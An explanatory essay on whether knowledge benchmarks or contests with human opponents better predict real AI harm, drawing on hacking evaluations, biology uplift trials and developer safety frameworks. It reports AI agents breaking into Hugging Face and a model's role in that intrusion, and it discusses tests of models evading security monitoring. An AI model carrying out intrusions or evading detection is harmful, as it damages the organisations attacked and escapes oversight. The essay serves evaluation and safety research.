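Testers had been scoring language models on exams, challenge boards and simulated networks long before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. To find out whether contest scores or knowledge-benchmark scores better predict such events, a researcher would need both kinds of score for the same set of models, and a later outcome that is not part of either test. If the outcome is success on a simulated network, a test on another simulated network will probably predict it well, but that is little evidence that the test would predict real break-ins.

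The scores must also not have affected the outcome. Developers add safeguards to models that score high for hacking, and release some of them only to selected organisations. None of the hacking cases in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report involved its strongest models, perhaps because few criminals could get access to them. A researcher who counted the crimes committed with each model might find fewer for the models with higher scores.

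No published study seems to meet all these conditions, and the evidence for now is indirect. A funded project in biology may come close. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces funding for research on how well benchmark scores track what AI can do in real laboratories.

### Models that all improve over time

Researchers often express predictive validity as a correlation, which is 1 when two measures rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. For example, a researcher could calculate the correlation between six models' exam scores and their later success rates in real break-ins.

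| Model | Released | Exam score | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40% | 14% |
| B | 2024 | 45% | 12% |
| C | 2024 | 50% | 10% |
| D | 2026 | 80% | 64% |
| E | 2026 | 85% | 62% |
| F | 2026 | 90% | 60% |

Exam scores have a 0.96 correlation with success at breaking in, but only because the 2026 models did better than the 2024 models on both. Among models released in the same year, those with higher exam scores were worse at breaking in. Release date alone would have predicted success better than exam scores did. A company that used the exam to decide which of the three 2026 models needed the strictest safeguards would choose the wrong one. A contest could produce an equally misleading correlation, because newer models also tend to win more contests.

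The research group Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own comparison of 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.73. It was 0.79 within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. But some of the benchmarks cover models released many years apart. METR's time horizon results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order.

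### One factor behind many benchmarks

If models that do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all of them, a single number per model may account for most of the variation in their scores. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in human test scores in 1904 and called the number *g*, for general intelligence. Factor analysis and principal component analysis can both calculate such a number and estimate how much of the variation it explains.

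A single factor explains much of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with a typical 40% to 60% for human tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports about half on a broader set of benchmarks. The methods and benchmarks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

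Part of this general factor reflects the passage of time. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, counting the same model at different effort settings separately. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. After Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so it could be zero or twice as large. Ryan Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, according to Zhu.

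The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. Four models are far too few to confirm a trend, as Krakauer acknowledges. If the trend is real, a single cheap exam is becoming a worse guide to a model's other abilities.

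Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. However, a mathematics exam would predict hacking ability reasonably well in a deep world, while in a contingent world a developer could train a model intensively for hacking without changing its mathematics score much.

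Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. A second, much smaller component, which was only borderline significant, separated out models that were good at operating computers but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Claude, which Anthropic had developed with a focus on coding agents.

### What a contest would have to add

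A contest could predict an outcome well and still be a waste of money if a cheaper exam predicts it equally well. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which examines tests of common sense, distinguishes criterion validity from incremental validity. A test has criterion validity if differences in its scores match differences in some relevant outcome outside the test. It has incremental validity if it adds information once general capability is known.

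One way to measure incremental validity is a partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that general capability explains:

partial correlation = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / √((1 − r₂²) × (1 − r₃²))

Suppose contest results have a correlation of 0.80 with the harmful outcome and 0.90 with general capability, and general capability has a correlation of 0.85 with the outcome. After controlling for general capability, the correlation between contest results and the outcome is only 0.15, although the contest seemed to predict harm well by itself. A researcher would need roughly 170 models to distinguish 0.15 from zero, and no contest with human opponents has tested nearly that many.

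Some contests add little by this standard. The ratings from Henniger and Poesia's puzzle duels agreed with established benchmarks about as closely as Epoch AI's benchmarks agree with one another.

Contests that people judge may differ more from benchmarks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their rankings on LMArena, where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. The two often didn't match. LMArena must measure something that the puzzles don't, but that could be a pleasant writing style, which has little to do with danger. A contest that correlates weakly with other tests is worth investigating, but the weak correlation isn't evidence that it predicts harm.

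Knowledge benchmarks rarely meet this standard either. According to Zhu, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) points out that checking a new benchmark against an old one doesn't help much if the old one was never validated. It instead examines 56 benchmarks together to test whether those meant to measure the same thing agree with one another and differ from the rest. But benchmarks that agree could still all fail to predict how a model would do in a real attack. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that researchers know well what justifies using a score to predict how a model will do on similar, unseen questions. Using exam questions to predict how it would do in a criminal attack requires further assumptions, which need testing.

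Four of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's predictive test imitate paid work or tasks that take many steps. For each of these four, Zhu predicted models' scores from their average score on the other 11 benchmarks, which explained 77% of the variation on average. Using three factors instead of one average raised this to 81%, although the advantage reversed under some other statistical methods. If live attacks on companies behaved like these benchmarks, a contest could improve the forecast only slightly. But all 12 benchmarks are automated tests on the same leaderboard, and none has a person trying to make the model fail.

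### Single tasks and whole attacks

The clearest numbers in favour of more realistic tests come from hacking. The security company Irregular ran several sets of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and AISI tested both models on its Zero Energy network.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
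| Single tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: current software and devices, no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Zero Energy: a whole company network | None | 11 of 11 completed runs |

The models look fairly close on the first two rows, but Zero Energy separates them completely. Someone who saw only the single tasks might have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was a modest improvement.

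None of these tests had a human opponent, so the difference can't come from people fighting back. It could come from the length of the attack, because a long test can magnify a small difference in how often models succeed at each step. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps would complete about 16% of its attacks, and one that succeeds at 85% would complete fewer than 1%. This is only an illustration, because real agents can often retry and Irregular's tasks are not the steps of Zero Energy.

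Difficulty also matters, because a test can't measure improvement beyond a score of 100%. On FrontierCyber, a fixed set of challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard group and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, while neither solved any of the hardest group. A fixed benchmark can therefore separate these two models if it is hard enough.

AISI found a similar pattern in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on a simulated network called The Last Ones. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on the network. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the network. A buyer or regulator who looked only at the short tasks would have overrated both Chinese models as attackers. AISI treats the network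 results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going.

The row on avoiding detection is the best hint that resistance tests something general capability doesn't predict. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in every other row, so a forecast based on general capability would have included an improvement at evasion too, but there was none. These tasks involve getting past existing security and monitoring tools, which makes them the closest of Irregular's tests to facing a defender.

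That is a lot to infer from one pair of models and 22 tasks divided among three subjects. The scores also differ between reports. In Irregular's earlier report, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98% on network attacks, 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 56% on evasion, each four to six points higher than in the later comparison. With the earlier figures, GPT-6 Astra would lead by only two points on network attacks and would trail on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had also solved all 22 tasks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra solved 20. Irregular doesn't explain the differences, which could come from chance or from changes in the test.

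GPT-5.6 Sol's high scores on single tasks would have been a better warning of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion than its failure at Zero Energy. One incident can't establish which test predicts better, but this one shows the risk of treating failure on a difficult test as reassurance.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes another design that could help. In a study for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools and half without. Because the participants had different levels of skill, the experiment can show whom AI helps and on what kind of task, which a score for a model working alone can't show.

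### Harm without an opponent

Much of the danger in biology doesn't depend on beating an opponent, so if only contests predicted danger well, this kind of harm would be almost impossible to forecast.

By early 2025, knowledge benchmarks suggested that the danger was serious. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of troubleshooting questions like those that come up in a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). The remaining question was whether a beginner could turn that knowledge into working experiments.

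*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on computer-based biology tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, those with AI scored 27.7% and those with only the internet scored 5.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. AI made no clear difference on a test that required long written answers, where the group with it scored 53.4% and the group without it scored 58.2%. So the apparent benefit depended on the format of the test, even when no laboratory work was involved.

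*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had leading AI models from mid-2025. The researchers chose the models for their results on biology benchmarks and used versions without safety filters.

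Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). By this measure, the benchmarks had badly overstated how much AI would help. But so few people finished that the success rate with AI could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times as high. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The benchmarks and the experiment are therefore both evidence that AI can help with parts of the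 work, but their results conflict on whether that help was enough to get a beginner through all of it.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required choosing the right DNA fragments from a list, which a person can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which seemed to show that hands-on work was the main obstacle.

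Many of the 56 had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been more skilled than the rest, so 41% is an upper estimate of how well the others would have done with good advice. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and handled badly written questions better.

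The reanalysis counts against the benchmarks, because models that beat most experts on an exam still failed at a computer task when beginners asked for help in their own words. But if the main problem was wrong answers, a better benchmark could have detected it, for example by using real questions from beginners instead of questions carefully written by experts. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

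Participants in the experiment were poor judges of how much AI helped. Over the eight weeks, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it had helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

Even an accurate measure of laboratory success would not by itself forecast harm. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future experiment found that AI multiplied success by five, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. Turner (2026) likewise argues in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that biosecurity test results fall far short of an estimate of real risk.

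These results count against relying on knowledge benchmarks alone, but they don't favour contests, because the laboratory experiment had no opponent either. Like Zero Energy, it required a long series of steps that all had to work. In both subjects, the tests that required finishing the whole job gave a different picture from the short tasks.

### Practical differences

| | Knowledge benchmarks | Contests with people |
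|---|---|---|
| Cost | Can be expensive to write, but cheap to repeat | People need paying or recruiting for every new test |
| Repeatability | Same questions each time | Opponents differ, learn and get tired |
| Saturation | Useless for ranking models that all score near 100% | Useless for ranking models that always win |
| Contamination | High risk once the questions are public | Low risk, but human opponents may secretly use AI |
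| Sensitivity to elicitation | Probably lower, since each question needs one answer | High: a persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate in a Turing test |

Benchmarks are not always cheaper to create than experiments with people. METR puts the cost of the laboratory experiment at $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Benchmarks save money later because a developer can run a finished one on every new model. Repeating the laboratory experiment would take another 153 people and eight more weeks, and the models would be out of date by the end. Simulated networks without defenders are also cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

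Benchmarks can saturate quickly. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and that a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model solved the six longest tasks in AISI's set every time. To keep measuring differences between models, AISI had to limit them to 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of what it allowed on its simulated networks. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the results comparable over time, but the published score understates what an attacker using more tokens could do.

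Contamination is harder to measure. The security vendor Penligent gives figures from OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench and 39% on an internal version from June to August 2026. The gap may exist because the model saw solutions to the public problems during training, or because the newer problems are harder.

### What the safety frameworks use

Frontier developers have safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what precautions follow. OpenAI's framework defines its highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", by what a model could do to real systems and doesn't mention a score. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in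 many well-protected critical systems without human help.

OpenAI can't test this definition directly without attacking real critical systems, so it has to rely on substitutes. In August 2026 it concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. It based this on expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations, and was still running benchmarks. It had put GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

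A safety rule that applies unless danger is ruled out needs different evidence from one that applies only once danger is proven. Knowledge benchmarks are most useful for ruling danger out. If a model can't answer basic virology questions even after careful elicitation, it probably can't guide a beginner through the work. A high score is much weaker evidence that it can, as the laboratory experiment showed. Contests are more useful for proving danger. A model that breaks into a network while skilled people defend it is clearly dangerous, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a hundred more copies. A developer could therefore run cheap benchmarks on every model and save contests for those that score well.

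Other developers' practice in 2025 was closer to the first half of this plan than the second. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its evidence on biological weapons included knowledge tests, expert assessments and an uplift trial in which people wrote plans with and without the model. Anthropic also tested models on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, though its policy had no formal threshold for hacking at the time. Google DeepMind used questions and expert review for biology, and hacking challenges for cybersecurity. None of these methods put a model against people defending a network, though the developers may have changed their methods since.

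Knowledge benchmarks seem least suitable for measuring manipulation, because whether a message persuades someone depends on the listener. Contests with people have produced some of their clearest results in this area, with AI out-persuading champion debaters. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its framework tracks, and its August 2026 statement mentions only biological, chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, meaning an ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations. Measuring that ability requires human listeners, ideally ones with a reason to resist.
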